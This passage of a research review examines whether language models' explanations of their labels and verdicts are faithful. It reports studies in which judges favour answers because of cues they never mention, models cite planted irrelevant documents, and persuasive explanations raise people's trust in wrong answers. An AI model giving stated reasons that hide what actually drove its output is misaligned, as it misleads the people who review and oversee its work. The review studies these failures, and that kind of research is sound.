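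Wang and Song also measured labels, not explanations. The Sheryl Crow sentence shows that a model can present memory as if it came from the text, but not how often this happens. They plan to release the raw responses, so someone could count how often it happens in the explanations of the 359 unsupported labels.

Longer, real texts raise a different problem, because they usually contain something relevant to the question even if they do not answer it. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) had ten open models read private Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents and predict how the adolescents had answered questionnaires about their experiences. The models had to give a score each time. The best method predicted moderately well how often the adolescents discussed mental health online, which the messages can show directly (correlation 0.38). The correlation was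 −0.22 for how much support they had received through social media.

Ding and colleagues then studied 204 of the models' written reasoning traces. In one, the model found friends offering help and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the adolescent had reported 0. The model had treated related evidence as an answer. In another, the model found no message linking social media to anxiety or withdrawal and treated that lack of evidence as a "no". It concluded that the score should be 0, but the adolescent had reported 3.33. Half the traces came from predictions with large errors, so they don't show how common these mistakes are.

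### Explaining an unusual day from sensor data

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the explanations themselves. They used phone and wearable data from American college students to identify 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student. Three models, Llama 3.2 (3B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and GPT-5-nano, explained what might have contributed to each unusual day.

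The models received one of three amounts of evidence about the same day. The smallest covered activity, sleep and mood over three days. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest added context such as location or the academic calendar. The models also received one of two prompts. The open prompt asked for an explanation and mildly reminded the model about uncertainty, while the bounded prompt told it to use only the listed evidence and not to propose causes that the data could not support. In total, the models wrote 14,922 explanations.

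A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it named a cause without support or inferred a psychological state. The score is the share of questions the judge answered "yes", so 0 means it found no claim beyond the evidence.

| Dataset | Open prompt, least evidence | Open prompt, more evidence | Open prompt, most evidence | Bounded prompt, average |
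|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.098 |
| GLOBEM | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.090 |

Under the open prompt, a typical explanation failed on two or three of the 16 questions. The biggest problem was unsupported causes. On average, the answer to the three questions about them was "yes" 39.4% of the time in StudentLife, 29.5% in GLOBEM and 32.5% in CollegeExperience. These are percentages of answers, so they do not show how many explanations had an unsupported cause.

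More evidence helped only in some cases. In GLOBEM, most of the improvement came from Llama, whose score improved from 0.123 to 0.016, while GPT-5-nano's worsened from 0.193 to 0.215. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can give a model more material for a plausible story without establishing the cause. For example, a deadline near a bad night's sleep is a plausible cause but not necessarily the real one.

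The bounded prompt reduced the average score by 37% to 42%, but some explanations still went beyond the evidence. On a day when one student had hardly moved and had slept for almost 14 hours, Llama wrote that it could not conclusively determine the reason, but it still offered interpretations. The judge answered "yes" to five of the 16 questions about this explanation. An explanation can also score low without being informative. One that only reports that sleep was below average can score 0, just as a generic explanation can pass a check for false claims.

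Wang and Song knew the valid answer to every question because they had written the texts, and the control names let them trace the errors to memory. Zhu and colleagues used real data but had no record of why a student slept badly, so their scores depend on a judge's view of what the evidence supports. Two of the researchers also scored 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether each contained any overreach, but they do not report how well the judge's scores matched theirs.

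The tasks also ask for different things. A model asked "What is this person's occupation?" can easily say that the text doesn't mention it. But "What may have contributed to this day?" asks for a cause, which sensor data can rarely establish, so even a cautious answer may count as overreach. Zhu and colleagues also used small models, much less capable than the three that Wang and Song tested, so their scores cannot show how often a current model would invent a reason for a label. They do show that giving a model more input does not always keep it closer to the evidence.

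## Whether the stated reason produced the label

Suppose a moderation tool shows a model the comment "Councillor Hale should find another job", along with a note that the platform has twice banned the account that posted it. The model labels the comment a "personal attack" and explains that "should find another job" insults Hale. The quotation is exact, and a lenient reader might accept that it supports the label. But when the same comment is run again without the note, the model answers "not an attack". The quoted words were there both times, so the label changed because of the bans, which the explanation does not mention.

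The quoted words may still have contributed to the label, since the model might not have labeled a remark about the weather an attack, whatever the note said. If they did contribute, the explanation is incomplete rather than entirely false, but it is unfaithful either way. Changing one thing at a time and checking whether the label changes can show what influenced it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) explains why a model's stated reason might not be what produced its label. The model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answer, without access to information about how that process works.

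### Changing a cue outside the text

Researchers can vary the information that accompanies a text without changing the text. Several experiments do this with model judges that compare two answers and say which is better and why. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers marked one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the marks. The judges consistently favoured whichever answer was marked as new. They also favoured answers marked as human-written over those marked as model-written, and their explanations never mentioned any of these marks.

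*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures, the share of verdicts that change after a swap and the share of explanations that mention the cue. If the first is high and the second is low, the explanations are unfaithful. But two overall rates do not show whether the explanations that mention a cue are the ones for which it mattered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore compares influence and mention case by case. Suppose a moderation team runs 100 comments with and without the note about bans:

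| | Explanation mentions the ban | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The ban changed the label | 6 | 24 |
| The ban did not change the label | 4 | 66 |

A faithful model would put every comment in the top left or bottom right cell. The paper summarises such a table with the correlation between influence and mention, which here is:

φ = (6 × 66 − 24 × 4) / √(30 × 70 × 10 × 90) = 300 / 1,375 ≈ 0.22

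A perfect score is 1. If explanations never mention the cue, as in *The Silent Judge*, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero. The share of omissions, here 24 of 30, is more useful in that case.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) also measured how the explanations change. They had one language model write two equivalent summaries of each document. Five small open models then judged which summary was better or called a tie. The judges saw the summaries in one of four ways: without labels, with summary 1 labelled as a language model's and summary 2 as an older summarisation program's, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative placebo badge. In a fifth condition, the judges gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then saw the labels the original way round.

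The researchers also compared three prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-first prompt told the judge to write notes on those criteria, with quotations. After the notes were locked, it asked for scores and a verdict based on them.

| Judge | Chose summary 1: no labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Placebo | Changed verdict after the labels were corrected: direct prompt | Evidence-first prompt |
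|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% | 15% |

The first four columns of percentages are for the direct prompt. Without labels, the judges split about evenly. With labels, they mostly chose summary 1, even when the labels were swapped. The texts were the same, so the labels affected the verdicts. But a preference for one label cannot explain this, because swapping the labels should then have moved the verdicts to summary 2. The paper calls the swapped-label result "negligible anchoring" in one place and "strong anchoring" in another.

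The verdict changes after the correction are also hard to interpret. Mistral always chose summary 1 under either set of labels, yet it changed its verdict 76% of the time when the labels switched during a conversation. It may have responded to the switch as it would to a hint that its first answer was wrong.

To measure the effect of the labels on verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compare each labelled condition with the unlabelled one. They divide the movement towards the verdict that the label favours by all movement, including movement towards the other summary and towards ties:

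label anchoring = towards the label / (towards the label + away from it + towards a tie)

For Gemma with the direct prompt and the original labels, all the movement was towards the label, so the score is 1. With the evidence-first prompt, 5 verdicts in 1,000 moved towards the label and 7 moved away, so the score is 5/12, or 0.42. Almost no verdicts changed, but the score alone looks like moderate anchoring, so it should appear with the size of the movement.

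For the explanations, they look only at pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict with and without the swapped labels. They convert each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The drift formula gives 0 for identical explanations, about 0.5 for unrelated ones, and 1 for opposite ones. The reported drift is 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges, which would require cosine similarities between −0.5 and −0.62. The explanations would then be closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. When the researchers instead made one summary wordier or more confident, drift was only 0.08 to 0.28. The high figures may be on a different scale from the formula.

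Each explanation also scored 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the label that the condition favours, and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other label. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the rest, so even Mistral's explanations were more often closer to the description of the other label. Showing that the labels changed the wording would require the same score for explanations that the judges wrote without labels.

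The study is therefore good evidence that labels can change verdicts, but much weaker evidence about explanations. It covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals.

The evidence-first prompt looks promising. With it, judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, and adding labels hardly changed that. Ties were usually right, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But with the criteria prompt, the share of ties fell from between 71% and 84% to between 8% and 22% when the original labels appeared. Stable verdicts under the evidence-first prompt still do not prove that the locked notes produced them, and Tapwal and colleagues call this kind of stability necessary but not sufficient. A simpler option for an annotation project is to leave the metadata out of the prompt.

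### Rewriting the explanation

If a model writes its explanation before its label, researchers can edit the explanation and have the model produce the label again. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, did this with three open models that rated stories and news summaries. For each error it found, a model listed the faulty passage, a comment and a severity from 1 to 5. It then scored the whole text from 1 to 5.

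Suppose a library closes on most Mondays according to a source article, but on every Monday according to a summary. The evaluator quotes "every Monday", comments that this slightly overstates the closures, gives the error a severity of 2 and scores the summary 4. The researchers then raise the severity to 4 and rewrite the comment to call the error a serious misrepresentation of the article, but leave the source and summary unchanged. The original score s comes from p(s | x, e), where x is the source and summary and e is the list of errors. The new score s′ comes from p(s | x, e′), where e′ is the edited list. If the list determines the score, s′ should fall below 4. If s′ is still 4, the edits had no visible effect on the score.

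The table shows how often the score changed, in either direction, after each of three edits. The first two altered the severity and the comment of every listed error by two steps. The third added an error covering the whole text, with maximum severity and a comment that it "completely compromises the quality of this text".

| Evaluator | Texts | Errors made milder | Errors made worse | Critical error added |
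|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 70B | Stories | 93% | 26% | 19% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Stories | 65% | 55% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | Stories | 83% | 75% | 44% |
| Nemotron, 70B | Summaries (SummEval) | 56% | 61% | 66% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Summaries (SummEval) | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | Summaries (SummEval) | 55% | 68% | 50% |
| Nemotron, 70B | Summaries (QAGS) | 43% | 44% | 51% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Summaries (QAGS) | 56% | 59% | 47% |
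| Qwen 2.5, 72B | Summaries (QAGS) | 54% | 36% | 24% |

None of the three evaluators responded consistently to changes in error severity. Nemotron was the most lopsided, since it nearly always changed a story's score when the errors became milder but seldom when they became worse. Qwen did not respond to the critical error in about three quarters of the QAGS summaries. Some unchanged scores are legitimate, because a score that is already the lowest cannot fall further. But in Nemotron's ratings of factual consistency on SummEval, more than 90% of the texts with the top score kept it when their errors became more severe.

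Some scores fell when they should not have. In the same ratings, about 10% of top-scoring texts lost points when the researchers reduced every severity by one. Deleting an error lowered the score in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of model and criterion.

Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the explanations have limited faithfulness, but an unchanged score could also reflect sound judgement about a false explanation. The evaluator still has the source and the summary, so it may reasonably disregard a comment that exaggerates a small slip. Scores that moved in the wrong direction are harder to justify this way. A score that always followed the list would have a different weakness, because an error the evaluator invented would also lower it. The test shows how much the score depends on the list, but not whether the original list accurately explained the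 score.

A program can remove the doubt about this step by calculating the score from the listed errors. TIGERScore, an older evaluator, does this by adding up penalties, much as Pita's fixed rule combines clauses into a label. The explanation is then faithful to the final calculation, but Terentowicz and colleagues report that TIGERScore agrees less well with human ratings.

### Leaving the explanation out

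In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges' explanations affect their verdicts. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question, and saw each pair twice, once in each order. A pair counts as inconsistent if the two verdicts conflict, for instance if the judge prefers whichever answer comes first. The judges explained their reasoning before the verdict in the main experiment and gave only the verdict in a follow-up.

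Ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without explanations on easy pairs, whose answers came from models of very different ability. On hard pairs, whose answers all came from one model, seven became less consistent and six more consistent. The judges' average inconsistency rose from 14.7% to 16.6% on easy pairs and from 41.3% to 43.6% on hard ones.

| Judge | Easy pairs: with explanation | Verdict only | Hard pairs: with explanation | Verdict only |
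|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

The effect of explaining varied widely between models, which can't be seen in the averages. Explaining helped Qwen3 a lot on hard pairs and made DeepSeek V3 much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's small changes are hard to interpret because models like it reason before they answer, so the shorter prompt may remove the written explanation but not the reasoning.

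Asking a judge model to explain itself before giving a verdict changes some verdicts, which suggests that explanations are not always an afterthought. But the stated reasons may still not be the real ones. Writing anything at length might give the model more room to work out its answer, even if the reason it writes is wrong. A useful control would have it write equally long but irrelevant text before its verdict. Consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate either, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, whatever explanations it gave.

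Another experiment by Feng and colleagues gives a better hint that content matters. They had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. The researchers think the judge had previously been inventing new criteria for each pair. The result suggests that an annotation project should fix its criteria in the codebook rather than let the model choose them for each text.

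### Planting a false source

A citation is also a kind of explanation, since it presents a document as the basis for a claim. As in the earlier Berlin example, a model can answer from memory and attach a suitable document afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim.

The last condition is difficult to test directly, so the researchers tested something that should follow from it. If adding an irrelevant document doesn't change the answer, the model should not cite that document. They used Command-R+, a 2024 model that its developer had trained to answer with citations. After the model answered questions from Wikipedia passages, the researchers copied a short phrase it had cited into another document.

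For instance, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. The researchers then inserted "Carl Weathers" into a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon passage, which contained no information about who played Apollo Creed.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases with the same answer phrase | Cited the planted document |
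|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant to the question but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as "up to 57% of citations" lacking faithfulness, but the figures are rates for planted documents, not for ordinary citations. The 12% is the clearest evidence. Citing a passage that is already about the Rocky films is a more understandable mistake, because the passage may appear to support the claim once it contains the actor's name.

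The result shows that the model sometimes cited a document because it contained matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. In the Carl Weathers example, the model also cited two of the original documents, which may well have supplied the answer.

When explaining a label, a model might mistakenly quote a passage just because it contains a word from the label's definition. A researcher could test for this by inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as "The museum has an exhibition about insults", into comments that the model has already labelled "personal attack". If the label stays the same but the explanation starts to quote the new sentence, the model is probably choosing quotations by their vocabulary.

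### Deleting the words a model selects

The most direct test of a quotation is to delete it and see whether the label changes. If the model still finds a personal attack after someone deletes "a liar and a coward" from the original comment about Hale, the quoted words were not necessary for the label. They may still have influenced it, because a comment with two insults remains an attack after one is removed. Deletion can also leave a broken sentence, which may affect the label.

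Brandl and Eberle partly avoid the problem of the second insult by measuring the model's probabilities, which can fall before the label changes. They first posted their study in October 2024. The latest version, which cites work from November 2025, replaces some of the older models and tests Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. After labelling a text correctly, each model selected the words that justified the label.

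The models' selections resembled people's only for some tasks. Agreement was mostly moderate for English film reviews, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For news articles about forced labour, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. It was lowest for "abuse of vulnerability", which has fewer telltale words than "excessive overtime". For evidence about climate claims, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.24.

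The words a model selects to explain its label can differ from those a person would select and still be the ones that influenced the label. On the film reviews and forced-labour articles, Brandl and Eberle masked the selected words step by step and measured how far the probability of the right label fell relative to the alternative. Overall, masking the models' words had at least as much effect as masking the words people had selected, especially while the first tenth of the text was being masked. The models' words also had more effect at first than words chosen by attribution methods, which estimate each word's influence from the model's internal calculations and often picked formatting markers and source labels.

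This is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the models' and people's selections. The researchers tested those words and masked the ones with the greatest effect first, whereas they masked the attribution methods' words in the order the methods ranked them. Masking the models' words in random order had a weaker effect. So the selections contained words that mattered, but the results did not show that the models could identify which mattered most. The study also left out wrong labels, for which a faithful explanation would be most useful.

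An older study, *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. The researchers trained three small models further on each labelling task before testing them. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, masking the words that Llama 3 selected changed 22% of its labels, fewer than masking random words (28%) or words chosen by an attribution method (46%).

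Fayyaz and colleagues also show how a deletion test can fail. Before the extra training, masking every word of the two sentences changed none of Mistral's or Llama 2's labels, because these models tended to give the same label whatever the input, so no selection of words could have passed the test. Anyone who uses deletion should therefore first check that removing the whole text changes the label.

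The two studies used different tasks, models and attribution methods, so neither refutes the other. Even in the older study, Llama 3's own selections did better than attribution on short medical biographies before the extra training. Training aimed at explanations may help more than training on labels alone. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method to construct one-word explanations and trained models on them. Measured faithfulness improved for almost all tasks and explanation styles. It is uncertain how far the improvement carries over to explanations written in ordinary sentences.

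### Predicting the next label

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the existing tests do not suit explanations that models write about themselves. One difficulty is that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so testing a model while it explains its labels may show little about how it labels without explaining.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical test. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will answer on a related input. A faithful explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate. The paper reports that explanations do improve these predictions.

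A generic explanation would do badly on this test, because anyone who has the codebook already knows that the model should look for insults to identifiable people. An explanation that "should find another job" counts as an insult is more useful, since it suggests that the model will also label "should retire" an insult. But the result depends on which related inputs the researchers choose. If they change only the comment's wording and keep the note about the two bans, the explanation may predict every label correctly, but it will fail when the same comment comes from an account with no bans.

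## How people and model judges rate explanations

Researchers can show people the text, the label and the explanation and ask how good the explanation is. This takes less effort than testing faithfulness, which requires running the model again on altered inputs. People can judge things that a search for quotations misses, such as whether a passage supports the label, but their ratings can't show how the model chose the label.

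### Why ratings range from 50% to 98%

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had six models mark problem passages in texts, assign each passage a category and give a one-sentence reason. The two tasks were to find errors in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts, and to find 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. Seven of the researchers then rated 216 annotations and their reasons without knowing which model had produced them. They marked 50.5% of the reasons correct, 12.5% partially correct and 29.2% incorrect. Most of the remaining reasons fitted a different category from the right one.

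The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better. Raters marked 58.3% of their reasons correct, compared with 42.6% for the other three models. With 108 reasons in each group, the margin of error on this difference is about 13 points. Only one person rated each reason, so how often two raters would have agreed is unknown. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier.

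The researchers also rated 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and judged 45.3% of them correct. This figure covers only the annotations, because the crowdworkers did not give reasons. They had worked only on the texts generated from data, which were also hard for the models, which got 48% of annotations right.

In some of their reasons, the models misread the data, for instance by claiming that there were no wind speed measurements when there were. Other reasons were irrelevant because they cited facts "missing" from the text. An omission does not show what is wrong with the words the model marked, though it may be a fault in the forecast. Similarly, a model might explain the label "personal attack" by pointing out that the comment gives no evidence that Councillor Hale lied, even though evidence is not one of the codebook's criteria.

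GPT-4o occasionally marked a passage as an error but gave a reason why the passage was fine. In one case, it marked a match report's description of the game's duration and explained that the description "aligns with the data". The output format put the reason before the annotation, so the model presumably wrote the reason before marking the passage.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports much higher ratings. Biskupski and Kleber rated explanations by three models that judged other chatbots' output, for example by deciding whether an answer encouraged harmful behaviour. The prompts asked for at most 50 words and told the judges to mention the parts of the answer that mattered. Up to 98% of explanations by GPT-4o and QwQ, an open reasoning model, were rated high quality. For the smaller Qwen 2.5 (7B), the share was 80% to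 86%, depending on the prompt. Biskupski and Kleber do not report how many explanations they read or what counted as high quality.

Some of the small model's explanations were too general or did not fit the verdict. In one case, a user asked how to steal valuable artwork, and the chatbot replied that this was illegal and risky and advised against it. Qwen gave the verdict "not_illegal", but its explanation was that the reply did not completely avoid information that "could be misused". The explanation did not identify any such information, and the reply contained none.

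The difference between 50% and 98% does not mean that one group of models explained its labels twice as well. An explanation of a wrong label can rarely be correct, so the result depends heavily on how many labels are right. Let a be the share of right labels, g the share of good explanations among right labels, and w the share among wrong labels. Then:

share of good explanations = a × g + (1 − a) × w

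Suppose raters accept 98% of explanations of right labels and 4% of explanations of wrong ones. In the span-annotation study, 49.5% of the annotations were correct, so raters would accept 0.495 × 0.98 + 0.505 × 0.04 = 50.5% of the explanations. If 96% of the labels were right, they would accept 94%. The two acceptance rates are invented, but the example shows that the task alone could produce most of the gap.

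Kasner and colleagues' models had to find the passages themselves and choose among 6 or 18 categories, and the sample gave rare categories as much weight as common ones. The judges in the other study only had to choose between two verdicts, and the best combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.96. The criterion may also have been looser, since an explanation can be "high quality" without being correct in every detail. Future studies could avoid much of this confusion by reporting g and w separately.

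### Explanations by people and by a model

Ratings of a model's explanations are easier to interpret if the same raters also score explanations by people. De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Classification*, made this comparison for 100 Spanish-language social media videos, some sexist and some not. Three experts wrote explanations of the labels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its own. The experts then rated both kinds from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They did not rate explanations for videos they had explained themselves.

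They scored relevance (whether the explanation addresses the video and its label), informativeness (whether it adds useful information) and groundedness (whether the video supports its claims).

| Rater | Relevance: human | Relevance: model | Informativeness: human | Informativeness: model | Groundedness: human | Groundedness: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.03 | 4.46 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
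| 2 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 3.89 | 4.03 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 4.37 | 4.09 | 3.89 | 4.17 | 3.91 |

The only statistically significant difference was the third rater's preference for human explanations on relevance (p = 0.03). Nine independent tests would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time even if no real difference existed. De Grazia and colleagues conclude that the model's explanations were of comparable quality. That seems fair, although each rater scored only about 35 videos, too few to rule out a modest difference.

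However, the groundedness scores may not reward specific explanations. One video ironically lists supposed male privileges. The human explanation mentions its claims that men do riskier jobs, retire later and often lose custody of their children. The model's more abstract explanation describes the video as minimising structural inequalities and reinforcing stereotypes about work and family. The rater gave the human explanation a 2 for groundedness and the model's a 4.

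This is one example, and the rater may have had a good reason. But the definition of groundedness requires only that the video support whatever the explanation claims. A generic explanation makes few concrete claims for the rater to reject, so it could score well. A project that wants specific explanations should therefore ask about specificity separately.

### Fluent explanations of wrong labels

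*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flags hate speech in tweets and explains each flag. It combines a language model with a list of derogatory terms and their meanings. Eighteen people from organisations that work on online safety and related issues rated the explanations in English, French and Greek. They scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for content (relevance, completeness and correctness) and separately for fluency.

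| Language | Flags that were right (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| French | 96% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Greek | 75% | 3.35 | 4.12 |

Liartis and colleagues found that when the system wrongly flagged a tweet, its explanation scored lower on content but was still acceptably fluent. They think this partly explains the low content scores in Greek, where the system wrongly flagged more tweets. The model may also write less well in Greek, which would explain why fluency fell too.

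The raters' most common complaints were irrelevant information and excessive length. Explanations of misclassified tweets tended to include extra details to justify the flag, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. A reviewer therefore can't assume a label is right because its explanation is well written. If researchers ask for one overall score, good prose may also make up for poor content.

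### Model judges as raters

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers often ask a model judge to rate explanations instead. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested three such judges on a task where a program can compute which explanations are useful. In this task, twenty language models explained why rule systems had refused requests for things like student aid or access to a document.

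In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation from Gemma 4 (12B) was that the family's assets were too high. This is true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

Let C be the facts cited in the explanation that the applicant could change, and let R₁ to Rₙ be the separate sets of facts that each justify a refusal. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision if and only if:

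C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to n

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every set. Here R₁ contains the assets and R₂ contains the home. The explanation cites only the assets, so it includes nothing from R₂.

Each judge rated 2,800 explanations of refusals with several possible reasons. It scored each one from 1 to 5 on whether the stated reasons were true, on whether changing exactly those facts would get the request approved, and on overall quality. Arunkumar compared the scores with the program's answers using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

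| Judge | Explanations scored 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC: correctness | AUROC: would the change work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The low AUROC for correctness may not be the judges' fault, because the explanation about the family's assets is correct and should score high on correctness even though it does not help the family. A more serious problem is that the correctness scores were also barely related to whether the explanation named a reason that the rules had triggered (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

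The pass rates would not reveal this problem, because a judge can approve about the right number of explanations and still approve many that do not name a real reason. Pass rates of 84% to 89% look plausible, since 74% to 97% of the explanations did name a real reason, depending on the model that wrote them.

Asking whether the change would work was much more effective for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma, but less so for Qwen. Even with a precise question, the judge therefore has to be capable and tested on cases with known answers. When Arunkumar put each question to Luna separately for 700 of the explanations, its AUROC for overall quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Answering the more precise question first had apparently made Luna's quality scores more accurate.

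These were rule-based refusals, and labelling text is a different task, but the same problem can arise in moderation. Suppose a comment calls Hale a liar and the mayor a crook, and the explanation of its removal quotes only the first insult. The writer could delete that insult, post the comment again and have it removed again. But one insult would be enough for a researcher who only needs evidence for the label "personal attack". So whoever writes the question for the judge must first decide what the explanation is for.

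For annotation, a precise question might be "Does the quoted passage, read in context, meet every condition in the label's definition?" Before relying on the model judge, researchers should test this question on explanations that people have already checked.

Reliable human ratings for such a test can be hard to get. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two automatic methods to extract the passages that seemed to drive its predictions. One legal expert selected passages from ten cases. A second expert rated these and the automatically extracted passages on whether they supported a finding of a violation and whether they were enough to reach one.

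Four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions to write the rating guidelines, more than there were cases in the evaluation. Among other things, they had to agree on when a passage "supports" a conclusion. The passages behind the classifier's predictions did well on masking tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from the experts' reasons.

Namazov and colleagues also compared three model judges with the second expert. The reference ratings came from one person and covered ten cases, so the comparison can show only how closely a judge follows that expert, not whether it could replace legal experts in general.

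### How explanations affect reviewers

Many projects have people review a model's labels, and explanations might help them find mistakes. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Princeton University and Microsoft Research tested a similar situation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, after seeing an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta.

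Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half had an explanation, and half had three links to sources, in every combination. ChatGPT wrote each explanation after being told which answer to defend, right or wrong. This resembles annotation in which the model chooses the label first and then explains it.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
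|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Confidence is the average of participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how confident they were in their own final answer. Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

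Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to wrong answers that had sources raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the benefit. People were also more confident with an explanation, even when Theta was wrong.

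Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, responses with explanations scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the responses also included sources, the scores were 5.99 and 5.44, so raters could tell them apart somewhat better. This is a reason to distrust ratings from people who cannot check the label.

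Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions might explain some of the drop in reliance.

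To see what these results could mean for a review team, suppose it checks 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong, and behaves like the participants:

| What the reviewer sees | Wrong labels corrected (of 50) | Right labels wrongly changed (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 11 | 312 |
| Label and explanation | 9 | 207 |
| Label and sources | 16 | 253 |
| Label, explanation and sources | 12 | 191 |

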